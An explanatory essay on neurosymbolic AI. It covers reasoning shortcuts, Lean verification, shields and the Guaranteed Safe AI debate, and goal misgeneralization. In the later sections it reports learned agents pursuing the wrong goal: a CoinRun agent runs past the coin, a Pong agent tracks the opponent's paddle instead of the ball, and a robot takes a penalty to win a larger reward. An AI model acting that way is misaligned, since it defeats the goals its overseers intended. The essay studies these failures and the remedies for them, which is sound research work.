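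ARC's check is far from perfect because it covers only the demonstrations. The strictest checker in wide use is Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs in which a small program verifies every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms in every case, including cases nobody has looked at. By Rocha and colleagues' criterion, the network that wrote the proof is off the path that determines whether the proof is correct, so the network's mistakes can't make an accepted proof wrong.

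In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could check by reading. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

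A neural network working with a mathematician, not Lean, found the proof in 2026. Lean has existed since 2013 and would have accepted a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis in any year since then if somebody had supplied one. Lean also can't check whether the formal statement means what its authors intended. People have to do that, but the statement is short, and they can skip the millions of lines beneath it.

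An ARC puzzle has no such statement. The system gets only two or three demonstrations of the rule, and a program can fit them all and still be wrong. Checking therefore adds less on ARC, and its benefit shrinks as the models proposing solutions improve. If a model gets 95.8% of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks right, a perfect checker could add at most 4.2 points. A proof with 17 million lines needs a checker even when its author is very reliable, because a single wrong line can invalidate the result.

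## Right answers from wrong concepts

Like Lean, the symbolic part of a neurosymbolic system can't check whether its statements mean what people intend. Its rules contain words like "pedestrian", but a network decides which images those words apply to. If the network is trained only on final answers, it can learn a wrong meaning that fits all the training data, which is called a reasoning shortcut. Exact rules don't prevent this, because the system still follows them when the meanings are wrong. Mohsenvand's CLUTRR reader took such a shortcut when it learned nonstandard meanings for some family relations.

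### Two bits and two rules

Suppose a network reads two images, each showing a handwritten 0 or 1. A fixed rule then computes the XOR of the two readings, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The training data contain only pairs of images and the correct XOR. Now suppose the network learns to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

| True bits | Network's reading | Correct XOR | System's XOR | Correct AND | System's AND |
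|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The system gets every XOR right even though it misreads every bit. More images wouldn't help, since the training data already cover all four cases. The mistake shows only when somebody connects the same network to another rule, such as AND, which is 1 only when both bits are 1. If the four cases are equally common, the system gets AND right half the time, while always answering 0 would be right 75% of the time.

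### Counting the readings that fit

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain when training labels and rules are enough to fix the concepts. Let g be a combination of true concepts, such as (0, 1), and let β be the rule that turns a combination into a label. A reading α gives the combination that the network reports for each true one, so in the table α(0, 0) = (1, 1). A reading fits the training data if

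β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in training

The correct reading always fits the training data, so the number of shortcuts is one less than the number of fitting readings the network can learn. If there are no shortcuts, a system that perfectly fits unlimited training data must have learned the right concepts. The proof covers systems in which hedging between two combinations of concepts with different labels never makes the answer more certain, which includes the common probabilistic designs.

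For XOR, a network that sees both images at once could learn any of 4^4 = 256 readings, because it can report any of four combinations for each of the four true ones. The combinations (0, 0) and (1, 1) share a label, so for each of them the network can report either one and still get the label right. The same holds for (0, 1) and (1, 0). So 2^4 = 16 readings fit the labels, and 15 of them are shortcuts. If the network has to read each image separately, the only shortcut left is swapping 0 and 1.

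The number of readings that fit depends on the rule. If the rule is 2a + b instead of XOR, the four combinations have the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3, so there are no shortcuts. With OR, three combinations share the label 1, so 3^3 = 27 readings fit. In general, each group of M combinations that share a label multiplies the count by M^M.

Whether a system learns the right concepts also depends on its training examples. Suppose a system learns to read digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the training set removes every shortcut. The sum 5 + 5 = 10 forces the system to read 5 correctly, which fixes 4 and 3, and then 3 fixes 2.

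Sums like 5 + 5 are especially useful for ruling out wrong concepts. Marconato and colleagues describe a test, due to Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, for systems that use one network to read each image separately. The test is to put the same symbol in every position of the rule and check whether different symbols give different labels. Addition passes because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 differ, while XOR fails because 0 XOR 0 equals 1 XOR 1.

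### Symmetries in the rules

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) treat the meanings of the network's outputs as unknowns and each training fact as a constraint on them. A shortcut is an unintended assignment of meanings that also satisfies every constraint. They trace these extra solutions to symmetries, which are ways of exchanging symbols without violating any constraint.

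In their main example, a network must assign the numbers 0 to 3 to four pictures, using each number once. It learns in training that the pictures of 0 and 3 add up to 3, and so do the pictures of 1 and 2. Swapping the two numbers within either pair still fits the training, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 solutions. Swapping the pairs with each other doubles this to 8, seven of which are wrong.

Takemura and colleagues prove that a set of facts can rule out wrong concepts only if no two symbols can trade places, but they also show that this condition isn't enough. Suppose there are three pictures, A, B and C, and the training facts are that B is one more than A and C is one more than B, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 2. Swapping any two numbers breaks a constraint, but A, B and C can still be 0, 1, 2 or 1, 2, 0 or 2, 0, 1, because moving all three numbers one step around the circle keeps both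 constraints true.

The number of labels needed to remove a symmetry depends on its kind. The circle needs only one, since labeling one picture determines the others. The four pictures need two, because labeling the first picture 0 means its partner must be 3, but 1 and 2 can still be swapped.

Deciding whether any shortcut exists is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every set of rules. However, a solver took about half a second or less on each of eight tasks from rsbench, a suite for studying reasoning shortcuts that Samuele Bortolotti and colleagues released in 2024.

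| Task | Wrong readings | Wrong readings if each symbol has to be used once | Fixed meanings that removed them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Kandinsky (patterns of shapes) | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR (rendered objects) | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | About 7, in 80% of runs |
| BDD-OIA (real driving) | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
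| SDD-OIA (simulated driving) | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | None found |

*From Takemura and colleagues. The search stopped at 10,000 readings. The last column counts the outputs whose meaning the researchers had to fix by hand, starting from the readings in the second column.*

The large counts are upper bounds because, for the last four tasks, the researchers used two to eight artificial examples instead of the full training data, and more examples could rule out more readings. Even so, the repair on BDD-OIA is discouraging, because removing the shortcuts meant specifying the meaning of all 21 of the task's outputs.

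### Pedestrians and red lights

BDD-OIA contains about 22,500 frames from car cameras, each labeled with the appropriate actions. Marconato and colleagues use a simplified version with three yes-or-no concepts: green light, red light and pedestrian. The car may go only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. One of the eight possible combinations therefore means go, and the other seven mean stop. By the formula above, 7^7 = 823,543 readings fit, and all but one are wrong.

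Most of those readings are too odd to worry about. In a more plausible one, the car labels every pedestrian a red light and every red light a pedestrian. It stops for both, so it drives correctly, and no amount of ordinary driving data would reveal the mix-up. But its explanations are wrong, because it reports a red light after stopping for a pedestrian.

Now suppose the same network is used in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows the driver to pass a red light in an emergency but never to drive on when there is a pedestrian. In an emergency, if there is only a red light ahead, the network reports a pedestrian and the ambulance stops unnecessarily. If there is only a pedestrian ahead, the network reports a red light and the ambulance drives on. Both errors occur even though the new rule is correct and the system follows it exactly. A formal proof that the ambulance always stops when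 the network reports a pedestrian would also be valid, but it would not guarantee that the ambulance stops for actual pedestrians.

Adding a rule can sometimes remove this ambiguity. With a rule that red and green lights exclude each other, the system can't label a pedestrian crossing in front of a green light as a red light. This works only if the training data contain such scenes and somebody thinks of the extra rule. It also isn't always possible. For example, adding a rule to ordinary addition would change what addition means.

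### Ten digits, three names

In MNIST-EvenOdd, the rsbench task with 35 wrong readings in the table, a network must predict the sum of two handwritten digits. Each training pair has two even digits or two odd digits, and the training set covers only 16 of the 100 possible ordered pairs. The even pairs are 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. A network can get all four sums right by reading 0 and 6 as 3, 2 and 8 as 5, and 4 as 7, because 3 + 3, 5 + 5, 7 + 3 and 7 + 5 give the same totals. With these readings, it gets only 0 + 8 and 2 + 6 right among the six other pairs of different even digits.

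| Wrong reading | Training answers right | Concepts right | Answers right after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR with 0 and 1 swapped | 100 | 0 | 50 (AND rule) |
| Driving with pedestrians and red lights swapped | 100 | 50 | 50 (emergency rule) |
| Even digits read as 3, 5 and 7 | 100 | 0 | 33 (new pairs of different even digits) |

*Percent, calculated from the rules, with every case equally common. The driving row covers the four combinations of pedestrian and red light.*

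Real systems learn readings like this. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained four types of neurosymbolic system on MNIST-EvenOdd with only the sums as labels. The systems identified between 3% and 13% of the digits correctly, while random guessing would get 10%. They used only two or three of the ten digit names on average, much like the reading with 3, 5 and 7.

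The type of system made little difference. DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to a label. Logic tensor networks use degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and the semantic loss penalizes a network when its outputs conflict with the rules. The three differ when the network is unsure about the concepts but agree when it is certain. Marconato and colleagues conclude that any fixed mapping from inputs to definite concepts is a shortcut for all three or for none.

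### Labels, extra tasks and prototypes

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts, but labeling takes a lot of work, and a few labels may not be enough. In the worst case, somebody has to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the labeled combinations and still get the concepts wrong in the rest. Even labeling every image of a 4 or a 9 in MNIST-EvenOdd helped little, and the three systems that Andolfi and Giunchiglia tried then had F1 scores of at most 0.22 on the digits. Large pretrained models could supply concept labels with less human work, but they also make mistakes on basic concepts.

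Training on several tasks at once can also help, because a wrong reading then has to satisfy every rule. If the two-bit system trains on both XOR and AND, a network that reads each image separately can no longer swap 0 and 1. A network that takes both images together as input still has three wrong readings, which mix up (0, 1) and (1, 0), because neither rule depends on the order of the bits.

One of the remedies that Marconato and colleagues propose has the same problem with order. For the system trained on 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, they suggest adding the products, 20 and 6, and write that only the correct reading then fits. But a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 also gets both sums and both products right. Adding the question "is the first digit larger?" to the sums and products would rule out this swap. Adding it to the sums alone would not be enough, because a network could read 4 as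 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1 and still get every answer right.

Some remedies need no labels. One is to train the network to reconstruct the image from its concepts, so that it can't call both 0 and 6 "3" without losing information. This doesn't stop the network from swapping the names of two digits, because each digit still has its own name. It is also impractical for real street scenes, which are hard to reconstruct from a short list of concepts. Another remedy, entropy regularization, rewards the network for using all the concept names about equally.

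Prototypes make a few labels go further. The network turns each image into a vector, and the prototype of a concept is the average vector of its labeled examples. Andolfi and Giunchiglia compute the probability that an image shows concept c from its squared distance d to each prototype:

P(c) = exp(−d(c)) / (sum of exp(−d) over all the alternatives)

If an image is at squared distance 1 from the prototype for "3" and 3 from the prototype for "5", the only other option, the model assigns probability 0.88 to "3". In an ordinary network, labeled images influence only the updates made on them. With prototypes, they also affect every update on an unlabeled image, because the size and direction of the update depend on how near the image is to each labeled concept.

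| Task | System | Trained on answers only | Pretrained on labeled examples | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | 8 | 64 | 97 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Semantic loss | 8 | 52 | 98 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Logic tensor network | 13 | 51 | 95 |
| Kand-Logic | DeepProbLog | 39 | 92 | 94 |
| Kand-Logic | Semantic loss | 35 | 91 | 92 |
| Kand-Logic | Logic tensor network | 36 | 90 | 91 |
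| BDD-OIA (F1) | DeepProbLog | 8 | 5 | 16 |

*Percent of concepts identified correctly, except for BDD-OIA, which has F1 scores times 100. From Andolfi and Giunchiglia.*

On MNIST-EvenOdd, the prototypes needed ten labeled images, one per digit. The pretrained systems got the same ten images and more than 150 altered copies but did much worse. Reconstruction, entropy regularization and full labels for 4 and 9 mostly failed when used separately. Combining entropy regularization with those labels worked about as well as prototypes for DeepProbLog and the logic tensor network, but gave the semantic loss system an F1 score of only 0.31.

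Kand-Logic shows three pictures of three shapes each, and the system must decide whether all three pictures follow the same pattern, such as having three shapes of one color. There are three shapes and three colors, so the systems trained on answers alone were close to guessing the concepts. Shortcuts don't fully explain their low scores, because prototypes also greatly improved the final answers, which would have been correct already if shortcuts were the only problem. Prototypes barely beat pretraining here, probably because the shapes look so alike from one picture to the next that altered copies of the labeled ones cover most of the variety. Prototypes also depend on having labeled examples of each concept. With DeepProbLog, F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no labeled example, and to 0.42 when two had none.

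BDD-OIA is much harder. The researchers labeled 126 frames with 21 yes-or-no concepts each, and prototypes raised DeepProbLog's F1 score only from 0.08 to 0.16, a gain about the size of the variation between runs. Prototypes reduced concept merging more clearly, from 82% to 35%. When the researchers added more frames with only action labels, the concepts of an ordinary DeepProbLog system with the same 126 labeled frames got worse, while those of the version with prototypes held steady.

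Some of the problem comes from the BDD-OIA dataset itself. Annotators marked pedestrians as present only if they were the reason to stop, so a frame with people crossing at a red light can be labeled "no pedestrian". Even a perfect pedestrian detector would lose points on such frames. Some frames also list both "move forward" and "stop" as correct actions. Marconato and colleagues list no remedy that has removed every shortcut on BDD-OIA, although several have not been tested on it.

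Renaming the concepts after training takes less effort but works only in some cases. If a network consistently labels 0 as "1" and 1 as "0", a person can look at a few examples and swap the names. Renaming can't separate 0 from 6 if the network labels both as "3".

### Systems that report their doubts

When removing the shortcuts is impractical, a system could at least indicate which concepts are unreliable. But ordinary neurosymbolic systems tend to be confident even in badly learned concepts. Many do so because they assume, for simplicity, that the concepts in an image are independent of one another.

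XOR shows why this is a problem. Suppose the images show 1 and 0. A system that can't rule out that it has 0 and 1 swapped should give (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of one half each. The XOR is 1 either way. But if the system has to store a separate probability for each bit, both are one half, and all four pairs get a quarter, including (0, 0) and (1, 1). It then gives only a 50% probability to an XOR of 1, when it should be certain. Training penalizes that, which pushes the system to become confident in one reading.

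The bears method (2024) avoids this by training five to ten networks to get the labels right while penalizing them for identifying concepts the same way. On the driving task, one network might call pedestrians red lights while another calls red lights pedestrians. Averaging their predictions gives low confidence in both concepts but high confidence in green lights, which every network identifies the same way. NeSyDM (2026) uses a single network, a diffusion model that fills in the concepts step by step so that each can depend on the others. Marconato and colleagues report that it matches or beats bears on how well its confidence reflects its accuracy and on how accurately it identifies concepts in unfamiliar inputs.

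These methods don't remove the shortcuts, but they show which concepts would be most useful to label. Labeling the concepts on which bears was most uncertain fixed shortcuts with fewer labels than choosing concepts by an ordinary system's uncertainty. A cruder check, which needs no special method, is to train several copies of a system separately and compare their concepts. If they disagree, the labels don't determine the concepts. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all the copies could have learned the same wrong concepts.

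### Good symbols without good reasoning

Learning the right concepts doesn't guarantee good reasoning either. In an April 2026 study of number puzzles, Shahid and Rothe compared two logic tensor networks that read the training digits equally well. Across all the unfamiliar puzzles, the multi-step system averaged 51.2% and the one-step system 11.3%. They conclude that compositional reasoning doesn't emerge from learning the symbols and needs its own training objective.

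The one-step system goes directly from the image to a finished solution. The multi-step system keeps a table of the probability of each number in each cell. At every step, it measures how badly the table violates the rules, adjusts the probabilities to reduce the violations, and commits to likely numbers. Training compares the table with the correct solution after each step, and a small network learns when to stop.

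So the two systems differ in architecture as well as training objective, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Shahid and Rothe say that the one-step design lacks the capacity for long deductions. A system that kept the repeated steps but was trained only on the finished solution would be a better control. The tests were also small, with 50 puzzles each, and the images were simple and artificial.

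The multi-step system's success with new digits is another case of right answers from wrong concepts, because neither system could name those digits. The multi-step system's network had placed them in separate clusters, with the cluster for 9 close to the one for 4. Sudoku requires only that the numbers in a row, column or box differ, so a solution stays valid if you swap two numbers throughout the grid. Takemura and colleagues describe this kind of symmetry. KenKen's arithmetic breaks it, so a system that mixed up 7 and 9 would get wrong answers there.

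## Whether rule-based systems stay aligned in novel situations

Some supporters of neurosymbolic systems expect explicit rules to improve accuracy on unfamiliar inputs and also to keep a system aligned, meaning that it keeps doing what people want in situations nobody prepared it for. They reason that a written rule stays the same when the inputs change, while behavior that a network learned from examples may not carry over. People can also read a rule and object to it, and sometimes they can prove that a system will never break it.

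### The claim at its strongest

Marra and colleagues point out that rewards and penalties in training only encourage good behavior, because a system can accept a penalty to earn a larger reward. A warehouse robot that loses 10 points for crossing a walkway and gains 12 for the faster delivery will learn to cross. A shield is a separate filter that checks each action the robot proposes and blocks the forbidden ones, so the robot can't cross however large the reward is. Shields can also work during training, which matters for machines that learn by trial and error around people.

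The most ambitious version of this idea is Guaranteed Safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defense of the proposal, describes its three components: a world model that predicts what an action could do, a safety specification that defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that uses the world model to check the action against the specification. The AI system proposes actions, and only those that pass the check go ahead.

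For example, an AI system might control the heating of a drying room, with the specification that the room must never exceed 50°C. In its world model, full power warms the room by between 0.5 and 1.5 degrees a minute. If the room is at 44°C and the AI proposes five minutes at full power, the verifier rejects the plan because the room could reach 44 + 5 × 1.5 = 51.5°C. It accepts three minutes, which can't take the room above 48.5°C.

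The world model here predicts a range for the temperature, not an exact value, and the guarantee holds as long as the true temperature lies within that range. The proposal's defenders call this a sound overapproximation. The drawback is that the verifier rejects some harmless plans. If the heater actually adds 1 degree a minute, the rejected five-minute plan would have ended at a safe 49°C.

In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark says he wants harm to be "impossible according to the laws of physics", because even a superintelligent AI can't break those laws.

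Guaranteed Safe AI doesn't require the AI system itself to want what people want. The defense of the approach concedes that it doesn't try to shape an advanced system's goals or intentions, and compares it to safety engineering. If anything stays aligned, it is the combination of AI system, world model, specification and verifier.

### A shield in fog

A shield protects people only if it represents the situation correctly, one of its rules covers that situation, and the rule matches what people want. Any of these conditions can fail even if the proof that the system follows its rules is valid.

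Suppose a vehicle's shield stops it whenever the sensors detect a pedestrian, and the detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 10% in fog. The vehicle follows its rule in both conditions, because the rule applies only to pedestrians it has detected.

We can see what the shield adds by comparing the shielded vehicle with one that has the same detector but relies only on learned stopping behavior, which works for 99% of the pedestrians it detects.

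| Weather | Failures to stop, learned habit | Failures to stop, shield | Failures the shield prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 110 | 10 | 91% |
| Fog | 1,090 | 1,000 | 8% |

*Hypothetical failures per 10,000 pedestrians.*

The shield prevents about as many failures in fog (90) as in clear weather (100). But the detector causes nearly all the failures in fog, so the shield prevents only a small share of them. This matches the results on photographs and family stories, where exact rules could not make up for misread inputs.

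A second sensor helps if it misses different pedestrians from the first. If a camera and radar each independently miss 10% of 10,000 pedestrians in fog, only about 100 will be missed by both. The gain is smaller if both sensors tend to miss the same people, such as small children.

A more cautious shield would treat the road as occupied until the sensors confirm that it is empty, and would drive only as fast as lets it stop within the confirmed stretch. Suppose the vehicle reacts in half a second and its brakes slow it by 6 meters per second every second. At a speed of v meters per second, its stopping distance in meters is

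0.5v + v²/12

With 100 meters of confirmed road, the vehicle can go about 114 km/h. With 20 meters, it has to slow to about 46 km/h.

This is another overapproximation, and it fails if the world model is wrong. On ice, the same brakes might slow the vehicle by only 1.5 meters per second every second. At 46 km/h, it would then need about 61 meters to stop, three times the distance it has confirmed is empty. The sensors can also wrongly confirm that a stretch of road is empty, so safety still depends on perception, though no longer on detecting distant pedestrians.

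Marra and colleagues mention two general drawbacks of making shields more realistic. A shield that accounts for uncertain perception may offer only probabilistic guarantees, and looking further ahead can take much more computation.

### When the rules are silent or wrong

Suppose a deer steps onto the road, and the shield's vocabulary includes pedestrians and red lights but no animals. The shield lets the vehicle drive on if its default is to allow driving unless a rule forbids it. If its default is to forbid driving unless a rule permits it, such as a rule that permits driving when everything ahead is on a list of harmless things, the shield stops the vehicle.

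The ability to abstain is an advantage of rule-based systems. If they refuse by default, they also refuse in cases nobody imagined, whereas a network that has learned to decline must first recognize that a situation is unfamiliar. However, a vehicle whose rules permit only listed objects will stop for every new kind of litter. Refusing by default also works only if the detector classifies an unlisted object, such as a deer, as unknown. If it labels the deer "shrub", the rule-based shield treats it as a permitted object and lets the vehicle proceed.

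A rule can also cover a situation and give the wrong instruction. Suppose the vehicle is crossing a railway line when a pedestrian appears on the far side. The rule "stop whenever you detect a pedestrian" would leave it on the tracks, because the rule's author was thinking of ordinary streets. The ambulance has the same problem if it keeps an ordinary car's rules, since it must treat red lights and pedestrians differently.

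A specification can also be too easy to satisfy. For example, a vehicle can obey a rule against hitting people by never leaving the garage. The defense of Guaranteed Safe AI recommends separate specifications for safety and performance, so that the system has to reach a goal while staying out of forbidden states. Supporters of the approach also want to use narrow AI systems to search a specification for surprising consequences. Such a search might well find the railway crossing problem before a vehicle reached a crossing.

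They argue that all approaches to AI safety face the gap between what people intend and what they write down, but that outsiders can at least read and dispute a formal specification. They contrast this with Constitutional AI, which trains language models on a list of written principles. People can read those principles too, but they can't easily tell how the principles affect the model's behavior.

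### Can a world model be good enough?

Most of the published criticism of Guaranteed Safe AI concerns the world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis, argues that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. He distinguishes four levels: the property people want, the specification, the program that implements it, and reality. Errors can enter between any two neighboring levels. He would prefer that researchers spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

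Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. That is a good argument against trying to prove properties of a network from its weights, but it mostly doesn't apply to Guaranteed Safe AI, whose verifier can check a proposed action without analyzing the network that proposed it.

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) illustrates these limits with a Mars landing. Engineers used a formal tool to verify the software that landed the Perseverance rover in 2021. The proof covered bugs in the code but not the parachute, the terrain or a faulty transistor. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and by one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk. By those figures, perfect software would have lowered the failure rate from about 50% to about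 40%.

The defenders reply that a sound model can be useful without being complete, and that a monitor can detect when the model is wrong. Suppose someone has insulated the drying room, so that full power now adds 2.5 degrees a minute. The three-minute plan passes the check, though it would heat the room to 51.5°C. But after one minute the thermometer reads 46.5°C, and the world model's maximum for that point was 45.5°C. The monitor detects the mismatch and switches off the heater while the room is still well below the limit.

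The defenders also describe a design with two controllers, an advanced one that normally runs the system and a simple one that can always bring it back to safety. The verifier only has to prove that the simple controller could still recover after the next step or two. This answers another of Dickson's objections, that guarantees will hold only for short periods. But both remedies need a safe state and enough time to reach it. A heater meets both conditions because it can be switched off, but an aircraft can't simply switch off its engines in flight.

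The defenders cite a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind as evidence that rough models can work. The robot trained entirely in simulation, where the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to model. Representing the rubber as three springs was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. The defenders acknowledge, however, that nobody has proved how inaccurate the spring model can be before the robot plays badly.

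The two sides disagree most concretely about DNA synthesis. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have proposed machines that provably can't make dangerous sequences. Dickson replies that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a human body for years, while a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. The defenders suggest checking each of the virus's proteins against the proteins on the surface of human cells. If none can get the virus into a cell, they argue, it can't infect anyone, so nobody needs to predict the illness.

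The rule about how viruses enter cells is an overapproximation, and its supporters admit that it would also block some useful gene therapies. It would still miss some harms. Dickson mentions that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell, which the rule doesn't cover. Hatfield-Dodds adds that biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, so the check might rely on an incomplete list of proteins or of ways to cause harm.

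Effects on other systems are hard to specify even when everything is software. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, one commenter accepts that a program could come with a proof that it has no buffer overflows, or that it never runs two motors against each other. But a database server elsewhere on the internet might have an unknown bug that an innocent-looking series of requests would trigger. Proving that a program will never trigger it would require a description of every system the program might contact.

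Omohundro answers in the same discussion that people should design systems to be verifiable rather than expect to verify existing ones. He mainly wants to protect infrastructure, such as computer hardware and cryptography, from attacks by AI. That narrower aim looks achievable, but another participant notes that an AI system could also act outside the protected infrastructure.

People are harder to model than servers. According to the defense, Guaranteed Safe AI is meant for systems that might be able to exploit human psychology. A commenter on the defense asks how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or write a specification that rules out exploiting it. The commenter also asks what share of valuable work would be covered if such AI were used only where formal checks are possible.

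The defenders largely accept this limit. They don't recommend the approach for chatbots, since natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety, and they think it suits electrical grids, supply chains and other areas with solid science and little chaos. Dickson, for his part, expects formal methods to make self-driving cars and drones safer. The two sides still disagree mainly about whether the areas formal methods can handle include the dangers that matter most.

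### What 180 million lines of proof cover

The effort of writing proofs used to limit all of these plans, but it has fallen sharply. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. For comparison, verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source software.

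OSS-Fuzz uses fuzz testing, which feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any of them crash it. Each library has small test programs that pass the inputs to its functions. There are about 10^2466 different one-kilobyte inputs, so testing leaves nearly all of them untried, while a proof covers them all. Anthropic reports that the work also turned up bugs that had gone undetected for years.

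The guarantee is precise and fairly narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 fuzz-test programs exit normally on inputs under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of the Linux operating system.

The proofs don't cover functions that the test programs never call, larger inputs, or other kinds of processor. A hardware fault could also break the guarantee. The proofs don't show that a library works correctly. For example, an image decoder that turned every photograph into a black rectangle and then exited normally would satisfy the property.

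This is good evidence for one part of the alignment claim. AI can now write exact guarantees at a scale that was previously out of reach, and these guarantees cover inputs nobody has tried. Dickson expected AI to help with this part, but he thought building models and specifications was harder, and the project largely avoided that work. Engineers had already written the test programs, "doesn't crash" is easy to define, and people designed the processor's instructions to be unambiguous. There is no comparable documentation for how pedestrians, patients and voters behave.

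### When a system learns the wrong goal

In all these examples, a person wrote the rule. Many systems instead learn their goals from rewards, and an unfamiliar situation can reveal that a system learned a different goal from the intended one. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The best-known example, which Lauro Langosco and colleagues described in 2022, comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin.

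In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles skillfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going to the right-hand end had earned the same reward on every training level, so nothing in training favored the intended goal. As with the bead-stringing machine, more data of the same kind would not distinguish the two goals, but levels with the coin in other places would.

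Symbolic structure helps a system stay aligned in novel situations if a person writes the goal. A planner told to "reach the coin" will go to the coin wherever it is, if the vision system recognizes it. But if the system has to learn its rules from levels where the coin is always on the right, it can just as well learn the rule "go right". That rule would be discrete and exact, but wrong in every level where the coin has moved.

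A readable rule does give people a chance to notice a problem, however. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested this on Atari games with agents called SCoBots. A concept bottleneck is a stage through which all information has to pass in the form of named concepts. A SCoBot has two. The first is a list of the objects on the screen, with properties such as position, size and color. The second is a set of relations between the objects, such as distance and speed, which fixed functions compute from the list. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers convert it into a decision tree that people can read.

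One of the games was Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer opponent's paddle constantly follows the ball, so its height is a good clue to the ball's height. Agents can learn to line up with that paddle and ignore the ball. They score well in the normal game, and nobody had noticed the problem before. Researchers usually explain a network's decisions with maps of which parts of the screen influenced them, and those maps had looked sensible.

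HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games, includes two versions of Pong that would hardly affect how a person plays but expose an agent's reliance on the opposing paddle to track the ball. In one version, the opposing paddle is invisible but still plays. The ordinary neural agent failed to catch the ball in this version, even though the ball was still visible. In the other, the opposing paddle stops moving after it returns the ball, so its position no longer shows where the ball is going.

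A person fixes a SCoBot by removing the opposing paddle from its distance calculation, so that the agent has to learn from the ball. Delfosse and colleagues report that this kind of guidance corrected the problem. In Kangaroo, another Atari game, guided agents completed the level every time, as the game's designers intended.

The symbolic structure made the Pong agent's mistaken reliance on the opposing paddle visible and easy to remove, but did not prevent it, because the paddle was one of the concepts the agent could use. Someone still had to recognize that the agent should not rely on the paddle. This is obvious in Pong, but a similar mistake would be much less obvious in a system that approves loans. The right concepts also differ between tasks. Color is useless in Pong, but in Ms. Pac-Man it distinguishes dangerous ghosts from harmless ones, so removing it everywhere would severely impair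 the Ms. Pac-Man agent.

Researchers can also guide a SCoBot with an extra reward, which is a weighted sum of its concepts:

extra reward = α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + …

Here each g is a concept, such as the distance between the ball and the agent's paddle, and each α is a weight that a person chooses. With a weight of −0.01, the agent loses 0.4 points when the distance is 40 pixels. This makes it easy to encourage the agent to stay near the ball, but badly chosen concepts or weights would teach it a new wrong goal.

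Across nine games, with three training runs for each type of agent, SCoBots scored about as well as ordinary neural agents or better. The comparison somewhat favors SCoBots, because they were given the list of objects while the neural agents had to work from the screen. An agent that mistook the opposing paddle for its own would play badly even with readable rules. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) addresses this problem with a SCoBot whose parts learn without labeled objects and whose final decisions come from a set of rules.

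Another limit of reading the rules, as Marra and colleagues point out, is that an explanation in terms of concepts is faithful to the symbolic part of the system but doesn't show how the network arrived at the concepts. For example, a decision tree may show that the agent follows "ball", but someone has to test the detector separately to find out whether "ball" tracks the actual ball.

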